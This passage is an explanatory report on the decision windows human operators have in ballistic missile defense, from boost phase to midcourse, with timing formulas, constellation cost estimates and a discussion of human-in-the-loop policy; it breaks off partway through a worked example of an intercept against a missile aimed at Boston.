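# How much time humans have to decide in ballistic missile defense, from boost phase to terminal intercept

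## The phases of a missile's flight and what a decision window is

Ballistic missile defense means destroying a ballistic missile or its warhead in flight. The missile burns its engines for a few minutes at most and then coasts under gravity, like a thrown stone. Its path is then predictable, so a defender can aim an interceptor at a point ahead of it. The United States has worked on such defenses since 1957. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost at more than $400 billion in 2020 dollars and concludes that no defense has yet been shown to work against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. Defenses against shorter-range missiles have done better, though none has been fully successful.

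The time a person has to decide when to fire at a missile varies enormously with the missile, the sensors tracking it and the interceptor used against it. People often conclude from missiles' speed that machines must make this decision, but whether that follows depends on the time available.

### One missile from North Korea to Boston

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly about 11,000 km. The flight begins with the boost phase, when the engines burn, which lasts three to five minutes for current missiles. Solid-fuel missiles tend to finish this phase sooner than liquid-fuel ones. *A Ballistic Missile Primer* (Fetter, 1990) lists burn times for each stage that add up to about 185 seconds for the solid-fuel Minuteman II and 329 seconds for the old liquid-fuel Titan II. The exhaust is bright and hot, so infrared satellites detect it easily. By the time the last stage burns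 out, the missile is a few hundred kilometers up and moving at about 7 km/s.

The midcourse phase is next, when the warhead coasts through space. It travels with the spent final stage, insulation and other debris, and any decoys the attacker has packed. A foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead because there is no air to slow the lighter objects down. The American Physical Society puts this phase at 20 to 30 minutes for the continental United States. The flight to Boston is at the long end. It takes 40 minutes, and subtracting five minutes of burn and one minute of re-entry leaves about 34 minutes of coasting. That fits the 35-minute maximum in the U.S. Army's field manual, *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023). An older Missile Defense Agency web page, *A System of Elements*, gives a maximum of 20 minutes, which is too short for a flight of this length.

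The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 km, and ends at the target less than a minute later. The Army's manual gives a longer range of 60 to 120 seconds for both intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles. Air drag separates the light decoys from the warhead, but only in the last ten seconds or so.

The United States has no interceptor dedicated to the boost phase. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), with 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California, covers midcourse. The Navy's Aegis ships also cover midcourse, but their interceptors were designed for shorter-range missiles. The Army's Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) and Patriot batteries defend against shorter-range missiles, mainly in the terminal phase.

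### Shorter ranges, shorter flights

Most of the ballistic missiles that defenders have faced in combat have ranges much shorter than 11,000 km. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, classifies missiles as medium-range between 1,000 and 3,000 km, intermediate-range up to 5,500 km and intercontinental beyond that. A missile built for a shorter range needs less speed, so it spends less time burning and far less time coasting. The Scud-B, a Soviet short-range missile, burns for 70 seconds, and China's DF-3, which has a range of about 2,800 km, burns for 140 seconds.

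Over short distances, where the Earth's curvature hardly matters, a missile fired at 45 degrees coasts for about √2 × v / g, where v is its speed at burnout and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 2.1 km/s, that is just over five minutes. The table pairs Fetter's burnout speeds with flight times from the standard orbital equations, which account for the curvature. These times are for the path that needs the least energy; a missile arrives sooner on a lower path and later on a higher one.

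| Range | Speed at burnout | Time from burnout to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 2.1 km/s | about 5½ minutes |
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | about 8 minutes |
| 3,000 km | 4.8 km/s | about 15 minutes |
| 11,000 km | 7.2 km/s | about 34 minutes |

The division into phases is less useful for short-range missiles. A short-range missile climbs to about a quarter of its range, so one fired over 300 km peaks at about 75 km. If the terminal phase begins at an altitude of 100 km, that missile has no midcourse phase. One fired over 500 km peaks at about 125 km and, ignoring drag, takes about a minute and a half to fall the last 100 km. An intercontinental warhead covers the same drop in less time because it is much faster. The familiar contrast between minutes in midcourse and seconds in the terminal phase therefore describes intercontinental missiles better than the short-range missiles a Patriot crew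 faces.

### What has to happen before an intercept

Every engagement runs through roughly the same steps, whatever the phase. The middle column of this table describes them for a defense like GMD.

| Step | What happens | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and forward radars pick up the launch, within about a minute | Machine |
| Tracking | Large radars follow the missile, then the cloud of objects it releases | Machine |
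| Classification | Is this an attack, by what type of missile, aimed where? Which object is the warhead? | Machine sorts; a person can check |
| Firing solution | A computer works out where an interceptor could meet the target | Machine |
| Authorization | Permission to fire at this target | Person or machine |
| Launch | The command goes to the interceptor | Person or machine |
| Fly-out | The interceptor travels to the predicted meeting point | Machine |
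| Intercept | The interceptor homes in on the target | Machine |
| Assessment | Sensors look for signs of a hit | Machine gathers data; a person can decide whether to fire again |

Computers work out the firing solution and steer the interceptor, so the argument about human control concerns the few steps a person could still perform: checking the classification, authorizing the shot, giving the launch command and deciding on a second shot. Authorization is easy to overlook. For example, the diagram of a GMD engagement in the American Physical Society's study has ten numbered events and goes directly from radar tracking to interceptor launch, with no step for authorization.

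Even in the slowest kind of engagement, a computer makes the final choice of target. A GMD interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a homing device about 1.4 meters long that destroys the warhead by ramming it. The vehicle's infrared sensor detects the objects in the threat cloud as points of light about a minute before impact, and it cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds. The onboard computer then picks the object to hit, using a stored description of the warhead and any data sent from the ground. A person who approves a GMD shot is therefore approving an attack on the cloud, or on the object in it that ground radar data suggest is most likely to be the warhead.

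### The decision window

The time available for authorization is what remains after the other steps have taken their share. With all clock times counted from the missile's launch:

W = L − F − S

Here W is the decision window, L is the latest time at which an intercept would still be effective, F is the interceptor's fly-out time to that intercept, and S is the time at which the first usable firing solution exists. To use illustrative numbers, if the defender must hit the missile by minute 20, the interceptor needs 8 minutes to get there, and the first firing solution exists at minute 6, the window is 20 − 8 − 6 = 6 minutes. If a radar closer to the launch site passes its track to the battery, a practice called cueing, so that the firing solution exists at minute 3, the window for the same missile grows to 9 minutes.

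A decision window closely matches what U.S. Army doctrine calls the "target engagement window", the period between the earliest and latest moments at which a weapon can launch an interceptor at a given target. In the Army manual's example, two Aegis ships facing the same missile have different windows because they are in different places. According to the manual, windows are generally smaller against shorter-range missiles, which spend less time in the air.

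Commanders can't spend all of W deciding, because messages take time to travel and a cautious commander will want a margin. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" for the period a defense sets aside, after the first estimate of the missile's path, to check whether the launch is really an intercontinental missile or instead another missile or a spoof, what type it is, where it is going, and whether the defense itself is working properly. A designer can set decision time anywhere from zero to the full length of the window.

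The formula also shows why the length of a phase is a poor estimate of the decision window. The Missile Defense Agency's page gives the boost phase an intercept "window" of one to five minutes, which is about as long as the engines burn. But satellites need time to detect the launch and determine the missile's direction, and the interceptor then has to fly hundreds of kilometers. For North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, the American Physical Society puts S at about 65 seconds and L at about 260. That leaves about 195 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight.

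The midcourse phase is long, but so are the distances. A GMD interceptor reaches about 7.2 km/s, and at that speed it takes seven minutes to cover 3,000 km. Waiting can also help, because sensors that watch the cloud for longer have a better chance of telling the warhead from the decoys. A defender who wants to identify the warhead before firing has a later S, and therefore a smaller window, than one willing to shoot at everything.

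In terminal defense, the decision window differs most from the length of the phase. If a warhead spends 50 seconds in the atmosphere and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it, the interceptor must launch within the first 20 seconds, or before re-entry if the intercept is to happen at high altitude. But if a radar has tracked the warhead down from space, the window may open well before re-entry, so much of the decision can be made while the warhead is still in midcourse.

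W can also be negative, in which case no intercept is possible, even if a computer fires instantly. Automation helps only when W is positive but too short for a person to decide.

### Who acts, and who gave permission

With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves that engagement. In GMD, for example, soldiers at fire-control consoles launch the interceptors. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, for example, engages targets that meet preset criteria unless an operator intervenes. If the person doesn't decide in time, a system with a human in the loop holds fire, while one with a human on the loop launches the interceptor. Supervision takes time too, and an operator who has four seconds to notice a mistake and cancel the launch provides little real supervision.

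Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses its own terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "human in the loop" to the directive's semi-autonomous weapons and "human on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the directive classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so a Patriot in automatic mode counts as autonomous even with an attentive crew. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which nobody has formally defined. In 2026 the White House ordered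 the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

A short decision window, automatic mode and pre-delegation are different things, though discussions of missile defense tend to confuse them. The length of the window depends on distances and speeds. Automatic mode is a setting on the weapon. In pre-delegation, before any attack, a senior commander gives a lower commander weapons release authority, the power to order an interceptor fired, under stated conditions. This removes the phone call up the chain of command, which may take longer than everything else a crew has to do. A person still makes the decision, even when a captain who already holds the authority orders a launch ten seconds after the alert.

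A crew may also switch to automatic mode even when it has minutes to decide, because too many missiles are coming at once. The directive that the Department of Defense replaced in 2023 covered both situations by letting human-supervised autonomous weapons defend manned bases and platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator with a 60-second window can spend the full minute on one missile, but only six seconds on each of ten that arrive together. Faster sensors, more operators, or a rule that lets one approval cover a whole salvo would ease the problem. With a single approval, a person still decides whether to fire but no longer judges each shot separately.

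Just Security makes a related distinction between what a weapon can do and what its owners let it do. Its main example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly find and attack a target by itself, though operators have used it with a person making the final decision. The same difference can exist in missile defense, so an automatic mode in a system's specifications is weak evidence that its crews need it.

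We need two numbers to determine whether physics rules out a human decision on each shot in a given layer of missile defense, or whether automation there is a choice. The first is W against a particular missile, and the second is the time a trained person needs to reach a sound judgment.

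## Calculated decision time in boost-phase defense

No boost-phase interceptor is in service, so analysts know the decision windows in this phase only from calculation. Much of that work follows a method that an American Physical Society study group used in 2003 and a second group applied to North Korea's current missiles in 2025. The physicists calculate the time of the latest useful intercept from how the missile gains speed, and the time of the first firing solution from what sensors can see. The time between the two, minus any decision time, determines how far the interceptor can reach. They use that distance to calculate where ships or drones would have to wait, or how many interceptors the defender would need in orbit.

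Decision time, the allowance for checking the launch before firing, is an input the analysts choose. The 2025 group calculated results with no decision time and with 30 seconds, and the difference is what the defense loses by taking 30 seconds to decide.

### From launch to the last useful intercept

Because clouds can hide a missile's exhaust, an infrared satellite can't count on seeing it until the missile has climbed to about 7 km. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, trace this assumption to the 2003 study, which estimated that the climb takes 45 seconds for a liquid-fuel missile and 30 for a solid-fuel one. Computers then need to track the liquid-fuel missile for another 20 seconds, or the solid-fuel one for 15, to estimate where it is heading. The first firing solution therefore comes about 65 seconds after launch for North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and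 45 seconds for its solid-fuel Hwasong-18.

The deadline for a boost-phase intercept falls shortly before the missile's engines burn out. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) considers a solid-fuel missile with a range of 10,000 km. If an interceptor stopped its engines four seconds early, the warhead would still fly about 8,000 km, far enough to reach the northwestern United States from North Korea. To keep the warhead from reaching Alaska, the interceptor would have to stop the engines about 12 seconds early. A defense that protects more territory must therefore intercept earlier, which leaves less time to decide.

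| Seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
| First firing solution | 65 | 45 |
| Latest intercept, protecting cities throughout the country | 260 | 145 |
| Latest intercept, giving up Alaska and the northern cities | 285 | 165 |
| Engines burn out | 289 | about 170 |

The decision and the interceptor's flight together thus have 195 to 220 seconds against the Hwasong-15, and 100 to 120 seconds against the Hwasong-18.

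A real defender might not be free to use the whole window. An interceptor that destroys the booster may leave the warhead intact, and the warhead would then fall short of its target, perhaps in China, Russia or Canada. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) concludes that a boost-phase defense would have to limit its intercepts to moments that minimize the risk of a live warhead landing on someone. That restriction would shorten the window further, though the report does not give the reduction in seconds.

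### The price of 30 seconds on a ship or drone

For interceptors on ships, drones or land, the American Physical Society panel draws a circle on the map, centered under the point where the interceptor will meet the missile. The radius is the horizontal distance the interceptor can cover in the time available, so an interceptor launched from anywhere inside the circle can reach the missile in time. The launch position also has to be out of range of North Korea's air and sea defenses, which the panel assumes extend 100 or 200 km offshore.

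For an interceptor with a top speed of 5 km/s, allowing 30 seconds of decision time reduces the maximum basing distance by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18, or about 4 km for each second. The reduction is less than the 150 km the interceptor would cover in that time at top speed because some of its motion is upward.

Whether the defender has time to decide depends on geography. The panel assumed a launch site in north-central North Korea, about a kilometer from the Chinese border. This favors the attacker because interceptors over the sea have to chase the missile from behind as it heads inland over China. Against a Hwasong-15 bound for Boston, a 5 km/s interceptor fired with no decision time could intercept the missile from a strip of the Sea of Japan if North Korea's defenses extend only 100 km. If they extend 200 km, the strip nearly disappears. A 4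 km/s interceptor could not intercept the missile from any safe position.

A Hwasong-15 bound for Los Angeles is easier to stop, because interceptors of either speed could probably reach it from safe positions by the 260-second deadline. If the defender is willing to leave Alaska unprotected, the deadline moves to 285 seconds, and commanders could use part of the extra 25 seconds to decide. The American Physical Society panel adds that North Korea would be unlikely to choose a flight path it knew to be vulnerable.

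The same method gives almost no decision time against the Hwasong-18. There is no safe position from which even a 5 km/s interceptor, fired automatically, could protect Boston. The same interceptor could protect Los Angeles from a very small area if North Korea's defenses reach only 100 km, but allowing 30 seconds for a decision eliminates that area.

The National Research Council committee had reached a similar result in 2012 with hypothetical missiles. It found that a 4.5 km/s interceptor, about the fastest that fits in the launch tubes of an Aegis ship, could not catch even a slow liquid-fuel missile bound for the continental United States unless the interceptor was launched from inside China or North Korea. The 2025 panel was slightly more optimistic, finding that such ships could make the intercept from a narrow band of sea if they fired with no decision time. The results differ partly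 because the real Hwasong-15 burns for nearly 40 seconds longer than the committee's model missile. The committee noted that range limits would defeat most boost-phase defenses even if permission to fire took no time, which means the decision window in those cases is negative.

Geography can also help the defense. A North Korean missile aimed at Hawaii would fly toward a ship waiting in its path, and the committee thought a 4.5 km/s interceptor could reach the missile in time if it had a more agile kill vehicle. The committee also thought an Aegis ship within 50 km of a vessel launching a short-range missile could shoot the missile down as it climbed. It illustrated the effect of distance with a hypothetical soldier 300 yards from a launch pad, who could destroy a missile at liftoff with a heavy machine gun and no computer.

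Those exceptions matter little for most shorter-range missiles, whose engines stop sooner and at lower altitudes. For a missile with a 1,300 km range aimed at Tokyo, the committee found that a boost-phase intercept was not feasible from any position outside North Korea's airspace.

### The price of 30 seconds in orbit

Interceptors in space can pass over North Korea without anyone's permission, but they don't stay there. Each one circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and spends most of that time too far away to help. The defender has to fill the orbits so densely that at least one interceptor is always within reach of every missile. The American Physical Society panel estimated how many that would take:

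| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network in operation, has more than 10,000 satellites. The panel used the later deadlines, 285 and 165 seconds, so even these constellations would leave Alaska and the northern cities exposed. The panel also assumed that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures.

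A simple rule reproduces most of the table. Each interceptor guards a disc of sky whose radius is its reach, R. The area of a disc grows with the square of its radius, so the number of interceptors needed, N, falls with the square of the reach:

N ∝ 1 / R²

The reach depends on how long the interceptor can fly:

R = v × (L − S − D − v/2a)

L and S are again the deadline and the time of the first firing solution, D is the decision time, v is the interceptor's top speed and a is its acceleration. The last term accounts for the time lost while the interceptor accelerates. The panel's interceptor accelerates at 10 g and takes about 41 seconds to reach its top speed of 4 km/s. It averages half that speed during those seconds, so it arrives about 20 seconds later than if it had flown at top speed from launch.

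Against the Hwasong-15, the interceptor has 285 − 65 = 220 seconds to fly, or about 200 after subtracting the time lost to acceleration. If the decision takes 30 seconds, 170 remain. The constellation must then grow by a factor of (200/170)², or 1.38, from 4,000 interceptors to about 5,500, which matches the panel's estimate.

Against the Hwasong-18, the interceptor has 165 − 45 = 120 seconds, or about 100 after acceleration, and 30 seconds of decision time leaves 70. The number of interceptors needed would therefore grow by a factor of (100/70)², or 2.04, from 16,000 to about 33,000. The panel's figure is 36,000, a factor of 2.25, which the rule would give if the deadline were 155 seconds instead of 165. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects because so little flight time is left.

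The rule is more accurate for ratios than for absolute distances. It gives a reach of 800 km against the Hwasong-15, while the panel puts it at about 1,000 km. Still, it gives a fair estimate of how many interceptors other decision times would require. Allowing 15 seconds for a decision would require about 4,700 interceptors against ten Hwasong-15s and 22,000 against ten Hwasong-18s. Allowing a full minute would require about 8,200 and 100,000. Each added second requires a larger increase in interceptors than the one before, because it takes a larger share of the remaining flight time.

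Protecting the whole country requires even more interceptors. With the 145-second deadline for the Hwasong-18, the rule gives 25,000 interceptors with no decision time and 64,000 with 30 seconds.

The panel assumed that each interceptor and its orbital housing would have a mass of about 600 kg, and that hardware and launch would together cost $32 million to $54 million per tonne in 2012 prices. On those assumptions, the 1,500 extra interceptors that add 30 seconds of decision time against ten Hwasong-15s would cost about $29 billion to $49 billion, or about $1 billion to $1.6 billion per second. The 20,000 extra interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-18s would cost roughly $380 billion to $650 billion.

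Those prices are probably too high now. According to the American Physical Society report, a large commercial rocket can reach orbit for a ninth to a sixteenth of the launch cost assumed in 2012. But launch is only part of the total cost, and the Congressional Budget Office found that cheaper launches alone would cut the 20-year cost of such constellations by 30 to 40 percent (Breaking Defense, 2025). The ratios in the table don't depend on the price of a satellite.

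### Paying with heavier interceptors

A defender could also keep the number of satellites fixed and make each interceptor faster. Wright analyzed this option with 2,000 satellites spread evenly along 20 orbits. Each satellite must cover a circle about 500 km in radius, and the target is a solid-fuel missile that burns for three minutes. If the interceptor fires at 45 seconds, with no decision time, it has 130 seconds to travel 510 km and needs to change its velocity by 4.4 km/s. If it fires at 75 seconds, it has only 100 seconds to cover the same distance and needs 6.6 km/s.

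That 50% increase in velocity nearly triples the satellite's mass, from 855 kg to 2,490 kg, because a faster rocket needs more fuel, and still more fuel to accelerate the fuel it carries. Across the whole constellation, 30 seconds of decision time adds about 3,300 tonnes. Stein and his coauthors give a 2026 price of $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch carrying 17.5 tonnes. At that price, the added mass would require about 190 extra launches costing about $14 billion, excluding the satellites themselves. They also expect about a fifth of such a constellation to need replacing every year, so the defender would have to keep paying for the added mass.

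Wright also examined Brilliant Swarms, a 2025 proposal by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton that would place the 2,000 satellites in clusters of five. The clusters are farther apart, so each interceptor has to reach 955 km. With 30 seconds of decision time, it has 100 seconds to fly. Even if it accelerated at 15 g the whole way, it would cover only about 735 km, so extra fuel wouldn't help. With no decision time, the intercept is theoretically possible, but the satellite would weigh nearly 20 tonnes, compared with the 40 to 80 kg Booz Allen proposed.

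Decision time requires a much smaller increase in satellite mass against slower missiles. Wright finds that against a liquid-fuel missile that burns for five minutes, 30 seconds of decision time would raise the mass of a satellite in the clustered arrangement by about a third, from 780 kg to 1,030 kg.

### Why the published counts differ

The National Research Council committee had also run its calculations with 0 and 30 seconds of decision time. It concluded that a defense would need about 700 satellites against liquid-fuel intercontinental missiles and as many as 1,600 to 2,000 for confident defense against solid-fuel ones, launched one at a time. Its liquid-fuel figure is higher than the 400 to 500 in the 2025 report, even though it assumed a faster interceptor, at 5 km/s. But it also assumed a missile that burned for less time and was launched from Iran, where satellites in these orbits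 are spread more thinly than over North Korea. The committee estimated that even an austere network of 650 satellites would cost about $300 billion over its lifetime, in 2010 dollars.

In *The "Golden Dome"*, Frederick Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the 2025 panel, estimates that a defense with 30 seconds to assess the situation would need 4,000 interceptors against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against ten, up from 3,600 and 36,000 in the 2025 report. Lamb does not explain the increase. It could be rounding, but by the scaling rule, a deadline a few seconds earlier would have the same effect. An earlier deadline would be reasonable, since he considers Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones and notes that a missile from the nearest Russian base could strike Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds.

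The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a national defense of the kind President Trump ordered in January 2025, now called Golden Dome, would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space-based interceptors making up about 70 percent of the acquisition cost. The estimate includes 7,800 satellites to stop ten intercontinental missiles, at a cost of $720 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). The number of satellites is about half the 16,000 interceptors the physicists calculated would be needed against ten Hwasong-18s with no decision time, probably because the CBO made a different assumption about decision time.

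Stein and colleagues tried to reproduce the budget office's result with their own model and inferred that the office had assumed interceptors would fire about 15 seconds after the missile's launch. The budget office did not state its assumption, but the inference is consistent with the scaling rule, under which moving the earliest shot from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce 16,000 interceptors to about 9,500. A shot at 15 seconds would come before the satellites in the 2003 study detected the missile, and Stein and colleagues conclude that it would leave essentially no decision time.

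Budget pressure could also push designers to cut decision time. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress in April 2026 that the Pentagon would not produce space-based boost-phase interceptors unless they proved affordable and scalable, DefenseScoop reported. Against fast-burning missiles, removing 30 seconds of decision time shrinks the required constellation by more than half.

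### What anyone could learn in 30 seconds

Firing immediately has drawbacks that a count of satellites doesn't include. At 45 seconds, a solid-fuel missile has been visible for only 15 seconds and in that time has moved less than 10 km in altitude or distance. Wright points out that the defender can learn little from this about what the missile is or where it will go. By 75 seconds, it has traveled about 70 km and used 40 percent of its burn time. Its first stage has also burned out, which confirms that it uses solid fuel and makes the rest of its path easier to predict.

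Waiting therefore improves the decision, whether a person or a computer makes it. Only a few interceptors are within reach of any launch, so one fired at a harmless rocket may be unavailable when a real attack follows. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could exploit a hair-trigger system by regularly launching cheap research rockets with exhausts that resemble those of its missiles, gradually using up the constellation's interceptors. In a defense against North Korea, interceptors fired by mistake would fly over China, and any that missed would come down in China or Russia.

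It is less clear how much of this judgment a person could make, but the National Research Council committee thought it would be very little. To fire within a few tens of seconds of detection, it wrote, the military would have to give the crew authority in advance, and even then a computer program would largely make the "decision", while people confirmed that the system seemed to be working properly. Civilian leaders would exercise control by approving the program's rules beforehand.

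This objection partly applies to a 30-second allowance too. The most informative evidence, such as the end of the first stage's burn, arrives partway through the 30 seconds, so a person who waited for it would have less time to weigh it. In a salvo, that person would have to judge several missiles in the same period. But an officer who already holds authority could use the time to stop a shot at a rocket that is visibly turning away from the United States, or one that matches an announced space launch. The calculations show that designers could provide the 30 seconds, but they don't measure how well people would use the time.

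### Launching before the track is firm

The National Research Council committee found it counterproductive to commit an interceptor earlier than 65 or 45 seconds after the missile's launch, even if sensors could detect the launch immediately. Committing earlier would gain time, but an interceptor sent before the defense knows exactly where to aim it may head the wrong way and need extra fuel to correct its course. The extra fuel makes the interceptor heavier, which is expensive if it is based in orbit.

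Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), two members of the 2025 panel, have since proposed a way around this in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*. They would give interceptors motors that can throttle up and down over a wide range. Once lit, an ordinary solid-fuel motor burns through its fuel in whatever direction the interceptor is pointing. A throttleable motor could start gently and save fuel to use as the missile's path becomes clear. In their simulations, an interceptor could usefully launch as soon as the defense identified the threat, with its aim updated continually in flight.

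If that worked perfectly, it would save the 15 seconds of tracking before the first firing solution for a solid-fuel missile. By the scaling rule, firing at 30 seconds instead of 45 would reduce the constellation needed against ten Hwasong-18s from 16,000 interceptors to about 12,000. Alternatively, the defender could keep all 16,000 and give a person the 15 seconds to decide. Both gains are upper limits, since an interceptor that starts gently and then changes course loses some of its reach.

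However, the proposal requires the defense to identify the threat first, which is much of what decision time is for. Early launch saves the time a computer spends refining the path, but it does little to help an officer who is still working out whether the rocket is a missile. Priedhorsky and Wells leave reliable early detection for later work and call it a significant technical challenge.

A defender might instead launch an interceptor on suspicion and let an officer call it off in flight. The officer would then have part of the flight time to decide, but as a supervisor with a veto, an arrangement known as human on the loop. Every false alarm would also use up an interceptor, since one that has left its orbit can't simply return to its place.

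### Seeing the missile sooner

Better satellites could shorten the wait for detection. Gregory Canavan, a physicist who helped develop the case for space-based interceptors, argued in 2003 that more sensitive sensors would let defenders fire interceptors 30 seconds after a missile's launch. The American Physical Society panel accepts that more sensors, or machine learning, might speed up the estimate of the missile's path and the decision to fire, but says nobody has quantified the gain. Booz Allen's presenters suggested that AI tracking would let Brilliant Swarms fire its interceptors very early.

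Wright doubts that this would be wise even if it were possible. A missile goes nearly straight up for its first seconds, whatever its target. A better sensor can detect the ascent earlier and more precisely, but it can't detect a turn the missile hasn't made yet. Software can shorten the time between seeing the evidence and acting on it, but it can't make the evidence arrive sooner. Earlier detection is therefore most useful for checks that don't depend on the missile's direction, such as confirming that the launch is real, that the sensors agree and that nobody had announced a space launch from that site.

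### Lasers

A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, which removes nearly all of the fly-out time, but it must stay on one spot long enough to heat and weaken the missile's skin. The 2003 study estimated that a well-focused 3-megawatt laser would need 5 to 20 seconds to do this, at a range of up to about 600 km against a liquid-fuel missile and 300 km against a solid-fuel one.

On those figures, a laser would give humans much more time to decide. With the stricter deadlines and the longest heating times, the decision window is 260 − 20 − 65 = 175 seconds for the Hwasong-15. For the Hwasong-18, it is 145 − 20 − 45 = 80 seconds, in a case where the physicists could find no safe position for a rocket interceptor to protect Boston. The shortage of time in boost-phase defense therefore seems to come mostly from the interceptor's flight time.

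A salvo would use up much of the gain, because a laser can attack only one missile at a time. At 10 seconds each, ten Hwasong-18s would occupy one laser for the entire 100 seconds between the first firing solution and the deadline, even if the beam took no time to move between missiles.

The larger problem is that nobody has built such a weapon. The Pentagon came closest with the Airborne Laser, a modified Boeing 747 that fired a megawatt-class laser through a turret in its nose. It destroyed several target missiles in tests, but the National Research Council committee found that all the tests took place at ranges too short to be militarily useful. The atmosphere weakens and distorts a beam fired sideways through it, so the aircraft would have had to fly in hostile airspace. Keeping two aircraft on patrol would have required a fleet of seven. By 2012 the Pentagon had reduced the program to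 research.

A laser in orbit would avoid most of the atmosphere, but it would have to be just as powerful. The laser that the Navy is installing on some destroyers produces 60 kilowatts, a fiftieth of what the 2003 study called for. The American Physical Society report finds widespread agreement that no laser on an aircraft, drone or satellite will be able to disable an intercontinental missile within the report's 15-year horizon.

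### Missiles that burn faster

Attackers can reduce the time available for a decision by using missiles that burn out sooner. In 2012 the National Research Council committee saw no sign that North Korea was developing long-range solid-fuel missiles, but warned that it might do so before a boost-phase defense was ready. North Korea has since tested the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about two minutes less than the Hwasong-15. To gain 30 seconds of decision time against a salvo of ten missiles, a defender would need 1,500 extra interceptors for the Hwasong-15 and 20,000 for the Hwasong-18.

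Engineers could shorten the burn further. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that the Soviet Union could build a solid-fuel missile with a 100-second burn by accepting a smaller payload. Stein and colleagues modeled such a missile and found that stopping even a handful launched from North Korea would take more than 5,000 interceptors with a top speed of 4 km/s, fired 30 seconds after the missiles launch. The model favors the defender because it assumes interceptors reach top speed instantly.

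The result is much worse when the interceptor's acceleration is included. Suppose the interceptor must hit the 100-second missile five seconds before burnout and launches 45 seconds into the missile's flight, with no time spent deciding. It has 50 seconds to fly and, accelerating at 10 g to a top speed of 4 km/s, would cover about 120 km. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor has 20 seconds and covers about 20 km. No plausible constellation could keep an interceptor that close to every launch site.

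According to Pentagon studies that Wright cites, designers could build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute. Such a missile would finish boosting within 15 seconds of the first firing solution. An interceptor could travel only about 10 km in that time, so automatic firing would be nearly as useless as waiting for a person to decide.

Decision time in the boost phase therefore depends on the type of missile and the number of interceptors. Against slow liquid-fuel missiles, a defender could gain half a minute by deploying about a third more interceptors, and could gain more time by adding more. Against current solid-fuel missiles, gaining the same half-minute would require more than doubling the constellation. Against the fastest missiles that engineers think possible, no number of interceptors would provide it.

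## Calculated decision time in midcourse defense

A warhead bound for the continental United States coasts through space for several times as long as its missile's engines burn, so midcourse defense seems to give humans the most time to decide. That time is still limited. In Fox News' *What would happen if North Korea fires a missile at the US*, Thomas Karako, who directs missile defense research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called an engagement "a game of minutes". By the calculations below, a crew in Alaska might have 15 minutes to decide on a shot, while a ship's crew facing a shorter-range missile might have two.

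### A GMD engagement from launch to intercept

Infrared satellites start tracking a North Korean missile within seconds, according to Sankaran and Fetter, though clouds can delay this. Crews learn of the launch within about a minute. General Paul Selva, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the heat signature would quickly reveal the type of rocket and where it came from. Radars would then establish whether the missile threatened the United States.

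The U.S. Army calls that judgment an attack assessment, and it has to come before any defensive action. It isn't always obvious because, according to the Army's manual, an enemy could disguise an attack as a space launch.

The engines of a liquid-fuel missile burn out at about minute 5. Radars in Japan and on Aegis ships pass their tracks to larger radars farther along the route. GMD's fire control software merges the data, monitors which interceptors are ready and helps the crew plan the engagement, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Once radars hold a track and the attack meets other criteria, the crew receives permission to fire, which may come from U.S. Northern Command. Soldiers then launch the interceptors.

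After launch, the software sends target updates through one of six ground terminals. The National Research Council committee reported in 2012 that each interceptor could communicate with the ground only twice in flight. About a minute before impact, the kill vehicle detects the objects in the threat cloud with its own sensors and selects one.

*Ground-Based Midcourse Defense Engagement Sequence* (2018), by Boeing, the system's prime contractor, breaks the same process into eight steps but gives no times, so the time available for authorization has to be calculated.

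### A worked window for a missile aimed at Boston

The following example is an illustration, not a description of actual war plans. It assumes that:

- The missile burns for five minutes and lands in Boston, 11,000 km away, at minute 40. It takes the path that needs the least energy, which peaks at about 1,300 km around minute 22.
- The first firing solution exists at minute 6, after radars have tracked the warhead for a minute.
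- The interceptor starts from Fort Greely, Alaska, where 40 of the 44 are based. The warhead crosses the Arctic and comes no closer to the base than about 2,400 km in a straight line.
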